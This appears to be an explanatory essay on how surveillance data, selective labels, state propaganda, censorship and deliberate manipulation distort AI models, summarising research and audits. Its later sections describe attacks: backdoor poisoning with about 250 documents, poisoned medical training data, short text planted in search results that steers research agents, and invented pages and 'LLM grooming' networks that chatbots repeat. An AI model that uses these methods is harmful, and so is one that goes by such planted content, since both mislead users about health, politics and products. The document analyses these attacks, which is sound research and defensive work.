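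China's Covid health codes were subject to both error and manipulation. The system gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine someone to their home. Some people received red codes without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022, after a scandal at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest. Anyone who later used those codes to study infection would have counted those depositors as health risks.

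According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, governments respond to the dilemma with "threshold whiplash", tightening control at sensitive moments and loosening it abruptly after a backlash. They cite China's sudden easing of Covid restrictions on 7 December 2022, soon after the protests, though economic strain also contributed.

### Where surveillance makes AI better

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) finds that repression and AI can strengthen each other. It combines data on Chinese AI firms, government contracts and local unrest since the early 2010s. Unrest in an area led its government to buy more facial-recognition technology, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts also innovated more, for both the government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Firms without contracts suffered no detectable harm.

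One explanation is access to data. A police force with thousands of cameras has more images of faces than most private companies could collect, and a contractor that trains on them can use what it learns in other products. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) reports that Chinese companies dominated the rankings in NIST's test of face-recognition systems. The economist David Yang, who co-wrote *AI-tocracy* and is not the Yang who studied censorship, has spent years trying to explain their lead.

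The two findings are compatible because the systems need different information. People can hide their opinions much more easily than their faces, since someone who wears a mask at a protest usually has to take it off at work. Police can also check a facial match against an identity photograph, but no government has a record of its citizens' private thoughts that it could use to check a prediction of disloyalty. Anastasopoulos and Lian make a similar distinction. They accept that AI can identify known people and filter predictable content, but doubt that it can pick unknown opponents out of a whole population. Eddie Yang's dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, likewise concludes that authoritarian politics both enhances and constrains AI as a tool of repression.

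Fewer protests are also weaker evidence of accurate AI than they may seem. Cameras that often misidentify faces can still keep people at home if people believe the cameras work. The government then learns even less about what people think.

### Outcomes that past decisions hide

The records of courts, banks and hospitals in democracies also reflect their earlier decisions. A judge can see whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if someone released him, and a bank can see whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the outcomes, or labels, that a model learns from exist only for cases where a past decision allowed them to be observed.

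Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans, 800 with regular incomes and 200 with irregular ones. The loan officer approves 750 of the first group, and 45 of them default, or 6%. He interviews the second group and approves only the 50 who show him large savings, but he doesn't record the savings. Two of these 50 default, or 4%. A model trained on the 800 loans will predict a lower default rate for people with irregular incomes.

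Suppose a loan officer approved 50 of 200 applicants, and 2 of the 50 defaulted. If the bank replaced him with a model trained on those loans and lent to all 200, it would expect 8 defaults. It would get 47 if 45 of the 150 people he refused would have defaulted. Testing the model on other past loans wouldn't reveal the error, because the same officer chose those borrowers too. Without assumptions about the people he refused, Manski's method shows only that the default rate among all 200 lies between 1% and 76%.

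The bank could lend to 20 of the 150, chosen at random. It should expect about six defaults, compared with about one if the model's 4% were right. This would give the bank a trusted sample with far fewer bad loans than if it lent to everyone. A judge can't as easily release dangerous defendants at random, so the missing outcomes are harder to obtain where mistakes are most serious.

If a lending model approves people who can't repay, their defaults enter the next training file and correct the model. But if it refuses people who would have repaid, nothing enters the file, so a bank that wrongly stopped lending in one neighbourhood could retrain its model every year for decades without discovering the mistake.

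A decision can also change an outcome that everyone sees. Suppose a hospital sends every pneumonia patient with asthma straight to intensive care, and most of them recover. Its records will show few deaths among these patients, so a model may rate them as low-risk. If doctors sent them home because of that rating, more would die. The records were accurate, but they measured the risk with intensive care, and the doctors needed to know the risk without it.

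### A loop in police records

In policing, such an error can become a feedback loop, because police use past records to decide where to patrol, and those patrols produce new records. Suppose two districts, East and West, have the same amount of crime. The police have 10,000 patrol hours a year and record 20 offences per 1,000 hours in either district. In the first year they happen to spend 60% of the hours in East, so they record 120 offences there and 80 in West.

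The table shows East's share of patrol hours in later years under three rules. Under the first, the police divide the hours in proportion to the offences that patrols recorded in each district the previous year. Under the second, they move another 1,000 hours each year to the district with more recorded offences. The third is like the first, except that the records also include 100 offences a year that residents of each district report.

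| Year | In proportion to patrol records | 1,000 more hours to the higher district | In proportion to patrol records and residents' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 55% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 60% | 90% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 60% | 100% | 50.6% |

Under the first rule, an accidental difference lasts indefinitely. A model that predicted East would have 60% of recorded offences would be right every year, although only half of the crime happens there. Under the second rule, the difference grows until the police have no officers in West and record no crime there. Residents' reports halve the difference each year, because they don't depend on where patrols go.

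The police could also divide recorded offences by patrol hours. They would get 20 per 1,000 hours in both districts and see that the crime rates are equal. This works only while some officers still patrol West, and only if officers spot the same share of offences in both districts.

The third rule can fail when people are afraid to call the police. If people in West distrust the police and report only 20 offences a year instead of 100, East's share rises instead of falling, reaching 69% in the second year and eventually approaching 83%. West loses most of its patrols even though the residents' reports are all true and the police treat every recorded offence equally.

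### When AI retrains on what it helped to spread

AI-generated text can create a loop of this kind across a whole society. People repeat what a chatbot told them, and developers train the next chatbot partly on what people wrote. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, work out when the errors in such a loop grow and when they die out. They measure "distortion", which is how far beliefs or AI outputs depart from the truth. If e is the average distortion in society and q is the distortion in the AI's output, the next round's values, once differences between groups have faded, are:

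- next e = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α × e + μ × (1 − κ) × q]
- next q = γ × q + (1 − γ) × e

Here μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and α is how much sharing between people amplifies a distortion. Checking or forgetting removes a share δ of the distortion each round, and filters remove a share κ of the AI's distortion before it reaches the public. When developers retrain the AI, a share γ of the data is old and the rest comes from society.

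Distortion grows if

(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ × (1 − κ)] > 1

and dies out if the left side is below 1. The share of old training data, γ, affects how fast this happens but not which of the two happens.

Suppose people get 30% of their information from AI, checking removes 20% of distortion each round, sharing multiplies it by 1.5, and nobody filters the AI. The left side is 0.8 × (0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3), or 1.08, so distortion grows. For distortion to shrink, filters would have to remove more than a third of the AI's distortion.

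This society would be unstable even without the AI, however, because the left side would then be 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, which is higher than with it. If people got 60% of their information from AI instead of 30%, the left side would fall to 0.96 and distortion would die out, even with no filter. Under these equations, distortion can grow only if α × (1 − δ) is above 1, meaning that people already amplify errors faster than they correct them. Bos and Bosi write that where people alone would keep errors under control, greater reliance on AI requires stronger filtering, but their formula gives a required filtering of zero in that case.

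This reassuring result depends on how the model treats AI. Sharing a distortion between people multiplies it by α, but getting it from the AI does not, and retraining only averages the AI's old distortion with society's. The result could change if AI-generated falsehoods spread faster than human ones or if retraining added errors of its own. The equations are also an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, and Bos and Bosi derive their results mathematically instead of testing them on data.

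Bos and Bosi also consider an AI whose distortion stays fixed, for instance because of a lasting bias in its training. Suppose sharing multiplies distortion by only 1.2, which is low enough that people would eventually correct their errors on their own. If they get 30% of their information from this AI, their distortion settles at about 73% of the AI's instead of disappearing. A propagandist who can keep a falsehood in the AI's output can therefore keep people misinformed even in a society that would otherwise correct its errors.

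## What language models learn from false, propagandistic and censored text

Bos and Bosi assume in their equations that retraining averages true and false text without favouring either. If training favoured the truth, a language model would filter out some of the falsehoods in its training text, and a propagandist would have to write far more to change its answers. Training may favour the truth because accurate accounts of an event mostly agree while mistaken ones differ, which could make the accurate version easier for a model to learn as it is trained to predict text.

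### Training on right and wrong answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the idea by training small language models from scratch on mathematics. His main training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the text and coherent in the other, where a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

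He then divided the probability that a model gave to the right answer by the total probability it gave to that answer and every wrong answer his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

| Model size (parameters) | Right answer's share, random errors | Right answer's share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
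| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest model gave the right answer 9 percentage points more often than it appeared in the training text. Even after training on similar problems without such errors, a model of the smallest size gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers it had never seen, so the smaller models' low scores don't mean that they favoured wrong answers. On a second set of training text, built differently, the preference for the right answer appeared at 12 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

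When the errors were coherent, no model favoured the right answer. The scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models assign higher probability to shorter strings. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

The customs official in the earlier example could also cope with random errors but not with coherent ones. Unlike him, a language model can't ignore random errors once it has found the right rule, because training rewards it for predicting the text, including its mistakes. If 30% of the answers to a question in the training text are wrong, a model that predicts the text as well as possible assigns wrong answers a total probability of 30%.

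### Why the usual test exaggerates the effect

Researchers usually compare the right answer with a single wrong one. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and a model has learned only that half of the solutions to such problems are right. It gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer is ten times as probable as any one wrong answer, so the model passes every time without any preference for the truth. On this kind of test, Krestnikov's largest model favoured the right answer in 87.4% of pairs, which is 37 points above chance, compared with 9 points when he counted all the wrong answers.

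The problem affected his own earlier work. When he replaced one false rule with two and chose between them at random for each problem, the smallest model's score on the usual test rose from 47% to 79%, but the right answer's share of the total probability stayed at about 48%. The first version of his paper used this rise as its central evidence for why models favour the truth, an argument he has since withdrawn.

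Users, however, benefit when the wrong answers differ from one another. A chatbot that always gives its most probable answer would always solve the problem with ten wrong answers, because none of them has a probability near 50%. Krestnikov also had his models write out solutions, choosing the most probable continuation at each step. At 86 million parameters, the models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, and those trained on coherent errors solved 35.5%. A hundred different mistakes in the training data may therefore do less harm than one mistake repeated a hundred times, even if training has no bias towards the truth.

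A model favours a coherent falsehood more often when that falsehood makes up more of its training text. When false rules produced 60% of the solutions in the training text, the model favoured the false version in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it favoured the false version in 90% of pairs. The usual test is fair here because each rule produces only one wrong answer to each problem.

### Errors that a model can predict

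Another experiment varied how predictable the errors were. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and the training text used one of them. In one version that answer was chosen at random, and in another it depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern a model can learn. For models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the right answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 43.1% to 44.7% with predictable ones.

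Krestnikov couldn't determine whether the figures were lower because the models had moved towards the false system or only because they had become less sure of the right answer. Counting only the right answer and the wrong answer that the rule picked, a model with 474 million parameters still gave the right answer 65.1% of the probability.

One coherent false rule, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct, also broke the pattern. The right answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, although there was only one false answer to compare it with. Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurements, so it is unclear which false rules survive training.

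The experiments suggest that a health ministry could mislead a model more by halving every death count than clerks would by mistyping the counts at random. But that goes well beyond what Krestnikov tested, and he makes no claims about commercial models, which are much larger. His models were trained only on mathematics or short passages of Wikipedia, while a commercial model is trained on many sources that describe the same events and then trained further to improve its answers.

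Real lies are also harder to keep coherent than a false rule of arithmetic. In the Wikipedia test, Krestnikov changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", along with other names, throughout half of the text. The models showed no preference for the true version. But a government that hides a famine can't so easily change every record of grain prices, burials and refugees. Text on these subjects might make a large model less likely to favor the official story. When Krestnikov added chained checks to the problems in one variant, the models did score better against coherent errors, but he measured this only with the usual test.

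### Learning which sources to believe

A model could also be misled less often if it learned which sources are usually right. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) provides early evidence that models can learn this without anyone designing them to. The researchers further trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that assigned made-up names to famous people, for example that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which served as labels for two sources.

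The same training text contained questions and answers about the made-up names. The answers always agreed with the reliable source and never with the unreliable one. For example, if the reliable source identified xyz as Cleopatra, an answer would be that xyz had been a queen. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model on new names from both sources, without any questions and answers. When they tested it on these names, it made more use of the statements from the reliable source.

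The researchers describe the differences as small but significant. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, was stronger in larger ones, and grew as the labels became a better guide to which statements were right. Unexpectedly, when they asked the model directly who the new names referred to, it did better on names from a source it had never seen than on names from either the unreliable or the reliable source, and they couldn't explain why. Names from the reliable source did come out ahead when the researchers combined the two stages of training.

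The model in this experiment had no access to the truth, and it learned to rely on a source whose statements helped it predict the rest of the text. If state news sites wrote most of that text, the model could learn to rely on them over an accurate independent site. It would then repeat Roxanne's mistake with her fuel gauge.

Models may also rely on style. Krestnikov cites *Formality Is Favored* (Li and colleagues, 2024), which found that models learning from conflicting claims tend to follow the more formal and better-presented text. This preference might help models reject anonymous rumours, but official propaganda is often formal and carefully edited.

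### Chinese state media in training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, tests whether real propaganda affects language models. It combines six studies, five about China and one that compares 37 countries. Eddie Yang, one of the researchers, also ran the earlier experiment on Chinese censorship. The team collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users President Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this material state-coordinated media.

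The first study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models, for wording from state-coordinated media. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with that media. That is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the topic. For documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

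Shared wording shows how widely official text spreads, but it doesn't show that a document is false, since a scripted article can correctly give the date of a party congress. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who removed all such sites would keep most of the matching documents. It would also be hard for a model to learn that the source is unreliable, because most copies appear on other sites. The matches remained even though CulturaX had already been deduplicated.

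Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the second study tested what those models had memorised. Waight and colleagues gave each model the first ten words of a typical 20-word phrase from state-coordinated media and checked whether it completed the phrase almost exactly. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included text from state-coordinated media.

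*Memorization Evidence*, on the paper's companion website, repeats the test with 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reports higher rates for newer and larger models. The comparison with the older models isn't exact, because the new ones were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much. The new matching rule also accepts the right ending anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply has more chances to match.

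To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues' third study further trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model with very little Chinese in its original training data, on Chinese scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general web pages. They then asked each version 144 political questions about China and used GPT-4o to judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. The model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

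All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect, which helps to rule out that any Chinese news would have done the same. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered that it was, while the model trained on the same number of scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

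The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. The experiment may also overstate the effect in commercial training, because the model read the state's articles last, and later text probably has more influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles the companies' own. They repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1.

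### The same question in two languages

Since the effect was strongest in Chinese, commercial models trained on state media should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, no different from chance.

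They then used language models as judges, which let them compare more systems. The Chinese answers were more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, so the difference persisted in the more capable models. In the fifth study, they found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, so ordinary users would encounter it too.

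The final study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. An answer in Turkmen about Turkmenistan, for example, is likely to draw heavily on text written there. Waight and colleagues asked about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the national language differed little from those in English or were slightly more critical.

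Waight and colleagues found the same result when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. They also asked about the United States and China in the same languages, to check whether some languages produce more positive answers about everything, and found the trend only in questions about the home country. But the 37-country comparison is a correlation. Countries with an unfree press may differ in other ways that affect what people write online, and people may sincerely praise their government or avoid criticising it out of fear. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that the influence of state-controlled media best explains all six studies together.

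The models in their main tests date from 2024 or earlier. *Cross-National Audit*, also on the companion website, repeats the comparison with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI and reports the same relationship with press freedom. It uses different judges and leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If models refuse the most sensitive questions, this removes the cases where state influence might be greatest.

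A developer could hide the difference between a model's answers in different languages by having it translate every question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove the difference but not the influence of institutions on the training text. It would also make that influence harder to detect, because a user could no longer find it by asking the same question in two languages.

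### Favourable answers and false ones

These studies measured whether answers favoured a government and didn't check whether they were correct. Suppose a user asks about a president's economic record. One answer says that incomes grew by 5% a year, and another adds that public debt doubled. Both answers could be true, but a judge would probably call the first one more favourable. The first answer could also mislead an investor who needed to know about the debt.

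Comparing answers in two languages also can't show which is closer to the truth. If English-language reporting on a country is unfairly hostile, the more favourable answer in the national language could be the more accurate one. To measure error, a researcher would need questions whose answers had been independently verified, such as how many people a flood killed. A tendency to favour the government is a reason to check a model's answers, but it doesn't show how many are wrong.

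Health authorities' publications, like propaganda, seem to affect what models say. Waight and colleagues found strong signs of this in a smaller study of vaccination schedules, which differ between countries. A parent who asks in the national language when to vaccinate a child may benefit. That benefit depends on the institution telling the truth, and a model that has learned its wording may give the answer without naming it as the source.

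### Text that is missing

A government can also change what a model learns by removing text. Suppose 1,000 documents give the death toll of a flood. Of these, 300 repeat the government's figure of 12, and 700 independent ones give a figure of about 200. A censor deletes 650 of the independent documents, which reduces their share from 70% to 14%. The government would have to add 3,900 documents to get the same share without deleting anything. In either case, a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text would give the official figure six times as often as the independent one.

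The two methods leave different evidence. A developer who examined the training text might notice 3,900 similar documents and remove most of them. If documents had been deleted instead, the developer would see only 350 about a flood, 300 of which agree, and filtering could not restore the other 650. Text in other languages could fill the gap if foreign reporters covered the flood, but many local events get no foreign coverage.

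An older study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), shows how censorship can affect training text. It compares Chinese Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since May 2015, with Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia whose editors must give their real names and submit changes for review before publication. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, and its size made it attractive to developers. But it had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, or on the activist Chen Guangcheng. When Yang and Roberts tried to create pages on some of the missing subjects, the site returned an error.

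Blocking a website can also reduce what people outside the country write. Yang and Roberts cite research which found that after China blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, users who could still reach the site contributed less because they had fewer readers.

The study used word embeddings, a technique from before today's chatbots that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. It measured whether the numbers for "democracy" were closer to those for words such as "stability" or "chaos". The associations of democracy, freedom, collective action and historical events differed greatly between the two encyclopedias.

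Yang and Roberts found that the difference also affected programs they trained to classify news headlines as positive or negative. The programs learned from the same labelled headlines, but some started with embeddings from Wikipedia and others with embeddings from Baidu Baike. The two groups made significantly different predictions for headlines that mentioned subjects such as elections, protests or the Communist Party. A company that checked only its labelled headlines would not have found the cause, which was in the text someone else had used to build the embeddings.

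The study doesn't isolate the effect of missing text. On sensitive subjects, Baidu Baike accepts only government media as sources, so the pages that do exist also contain the state's wording. The method also can't measure the effect of a word's complete absence, because it can compare a word only if both encyclopedias use it, and Yang and Roberts had to drop six words from their list for this reason. Waight and colleagues' training experiment only added text. To measure the effect of removal alone, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the deleted documents and ask both about the same events.

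### How few corrupted documents can matter

State media put millions of documents online, but someone with a narrower aim may need far fewer to influence a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 corrupted documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

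The contamination rate from the same 250 documents was therefore more than 20 times lower in the largest models, but those models were no safer. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* puts the corrupted share at 0.00016% of the training data. A developer who relied on the contamination rate alone would wrongly expect collecting more text to reduce the risk. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the corrupted examples appeared during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model.

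A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the model has learned about the trigger. A false claim about a well-known subject is contradicted by many true ones, so the result doesn't imply that 250 articles could make a model place Paris in Germany. They might have more effect on its answers about a small town's water supply if hardly anyone else has written about it, but Souly and colleagues didn't test this. Anthropic, the AI company that carried out the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, notes that the backdoors were simple and produced low-stakes behaviour.

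In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a popular set of training text, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government agency. The false information made up only 0.001% of the data, or one part in 100,000. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8% in the experiment.

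The corrupted models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks. NYU Langone, the hospital where Alber's team works, says the most popular open medical benchmarks also failed to detect them. A good average score can hide many errors on a single subject, as with the chatbot that did badly only on questions about one province. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark performance can't be the main sign that a medical model is safe, and recommends also testing for deliberate misinformation.

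Alber and colleagues also built a tool that compares the medical claims in a model's answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The tool identified 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

Most alarms would be false if harmful passages were rare, as in a government's search for a few opponents among millions of people. If half of the passages in the test were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 1 in 100 passages were harmful in ordinary use, the check would flag about 2,185 of every 10,000, and only 92 of those would be harmful. A hospital could still use the check to send doubtful answers to a doctor, but it would need enough doctors to read them.

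The check doesn't depend on knowing which training documents were false, so it could also catch some mistakes that nobody planted. It needs a graph that is correct and covers the claim being checked. Researchers established long ago which common drugs are dangerous together, so a graph can include those interactions. But if a manufacturer conceals a new drug's side effects, the graph will probably lack them too, and the check would have no basis for rejecting an answer that the drug is safe.

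## Systems that answer from live sources someone has manipulated

Searching the web keeps an assistant's answers current, but it also lets anyone who can publish a page try to change them. The assistant can find a side effect that a patients' group reported this morning, which a medical database would lack, as well as a page that the manufacturer's publicity firm put up an hour later.

### From question to answer

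A false page has to get through four steps to affect an answer. First, the system turns the user's question into search queries, so the page has to be about something people ask. A search engine then ranks the matching pages, and the false one has to come near the top, which is harder when many established sites cover the subject. Next, the system selects passages to read, often only the short extract from each search result, and the false passage has to look relevant. Finally, a language model writes the answer, and it may reject the false claim if the other passages or what it learned in training contradict it.

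The wording of a user's question can make the system more likely to retrieve a false page. If someone asks why a mayor resigned, but she never did, the system will search for pages about her resignation, and the best matches may be the pages where someone made it up.

Deep-research agents run dozens of searches and write a long report with sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that running many searches often doesn't dilute a single false page, because different searches on a topic keep returning the same few pages. Many of these are forum threads or wiki articles that anyone can add to. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, user-written pages made up 17–23% of the pages that three open agents retrieved. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

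The researchers tested the danger without posting anything online, by altering search results before they reached the agent. Adding as few as 13 words to the extract from one page could make an agent's report mention whatever the words promoted, such as a restaurant that didn't exist. This happened in 38–51% of reports when the search returned the altered extract. When the agents read whole forum threads, in which the added text made up at most 4% of the thread, 30–53% of reports mentioned what it promoted. In a separate test with 460 questions about risky dietary supplements, altering one page led agents to recommend a made-up compound 10% of the time.

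This paper led to press reports in June 2026 that short user comments can sway AI search. One of them, *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (Antipov, 2026), explains that models often assess a passage by how closely it matches the query, not by how reliable its source is. It also includes a reply from Reddit, the discussion site, saying that it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns. The headline names ChatGPT, but Zhang and colleagues attacked only the open agents, because a full test of the commercial ones would have meant putting false text on the live web. They did find that 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research led to pages written by users. The restaurant and the compound were also invented, and no other page contradicted the claims about them, so the results don't show that a comment could overturn a well-documented fact.

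### One invented page

In February 2026 a BBC journalist published a post on his own website claiming to be the world's best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. The post described an event that never took place. Within 24 hours leading AI systems were citing the post as fact, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*.

The post had little competition because nobody else had written about the subject. Researchers call this a data void, a topic with so little credible material that poor sources dominate search results. Most voids exist because reporters had no reason to cover something, but the journalist created this one by inventing the subject. A careful reader could have used the argument from silence and treated the lack of any other source as evidence against the claim, since a real contest would probably have left results,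 photographs or at least another web page.

Google's spam policy now explicitly prohibits manipulating its AI search answers, according to India TV's report on a BBC follow-up. Google says this only clarifies what it already prohibited. Researchers have since noticed that chatbots sometimes add warnings or leave out doubtful sites, but without counts, these observations don't show how often a new invented page would succeed. Repeating the test with the same claim wouldn't show it either, because so many articles now describe the hoax that chatbots no longer lack other sources on it.

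Propagandists have used voids in the same way. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike in Ukraine. The Danish military denied having any such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story. When Sadeghi's team asked about the massacre at Bucha, which news organisations had covered in many languages, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

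### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin figures. By one estimate it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet two of its English-language sites each had only about 1,000 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) argues that the articles are intended for AI systems. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models.

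NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. A few weeks later, a team from universities in Britain and Switzerland tested four chatbots and got a figure of 5%. They published their results as Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
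|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each asked eight times per chatbot |
| Wording | Neutral, leading or malicious | Neutral, with a yes or no required |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

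The wording probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard's leading prompts treated the false claim as true, and its malicious ones tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. For example, NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it.

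Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 5% of its answers to neutral prompts, 30% to leading prompts and 65% to malicious prompts. An audit that uses the three types equally would find a rate of 33%, and one that uses only neutral prompts would find 5%. Both figures would be correct. The 5% rate is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether a rumour is true. The 30% rate is more relevant to someone who already believes the rumour, because they are more likely to ask a leading question. The 65% rate measures how useful the chatbot is to a propagandist.

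The scoring also matters, but probably less. In the university study, 34 answers linked to the network, and four of them used the link to support a false claim. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) sorts the other 30 by how they presented the link. Ten mentioned conflicting reports and ten called the claim unverified. NewsGuard might have counted those 20 as failures. Including them would raise the failure rate only from 5% to about 10%, although cautious answers that linked to other sites could add more.

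Neither explanation accounts for all the results. When NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots still said yes. The university team asked the same question on 22 April 2025, after NewsGuard had published a widely cited report explaining that the video was staged, so a chatbot that searched the web could have found the correction. In November, UTS (2025) described an informal repeat of the Azov and Truth Social questions, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

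The two audits differ by a factor of almost seven on how often chatbots repeated the network's claims, but they are closer on how often chatbots cited its pages. Leaving out the two chatbots that don't cite sources raises NewsGuard's figure from 12% to 16%, about twice the university team's 8%.

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids instead of grooming. They argue that if the network had influenced chatbots generally, links to it should have appeared in answers to all sorts of questions. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, and none in answers to the three broad ones, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine.

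This is good evidence that data voids matter, but an operation could also succeed by filling them. The researchers accept that possibility but reply that a network targeting voids would choose obscure subjects, whereas Pravda republishes whatever pro-Kremlin sources produce. This argument concerns the network's intentions, and a false answer misleads the user regardless of them. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, also attributes many of the failures to data voids, so the two sides disagree less about the mechanism than about how much Russia is to blame.

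The overall rate of 8% is also an average of very uneven results. Microsoft's Copilot answered each question eight times. It linked to the network in every answer to three questions (one of them about NATO facilities in Odesa), in half its answers to a fourth, and in none of its answers to the other nine. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that ordinary users are unlikely to meet such content. That may be true of people asking about the war in general, but an analyst who needs to know about military sites in one city has to ask a narrow question like the one about Odesa.

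NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it offers AI companies testing services and access to its database of false claims. The university researchers declare no competing interests. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, without which outsiders can't judge how hard the questions were.

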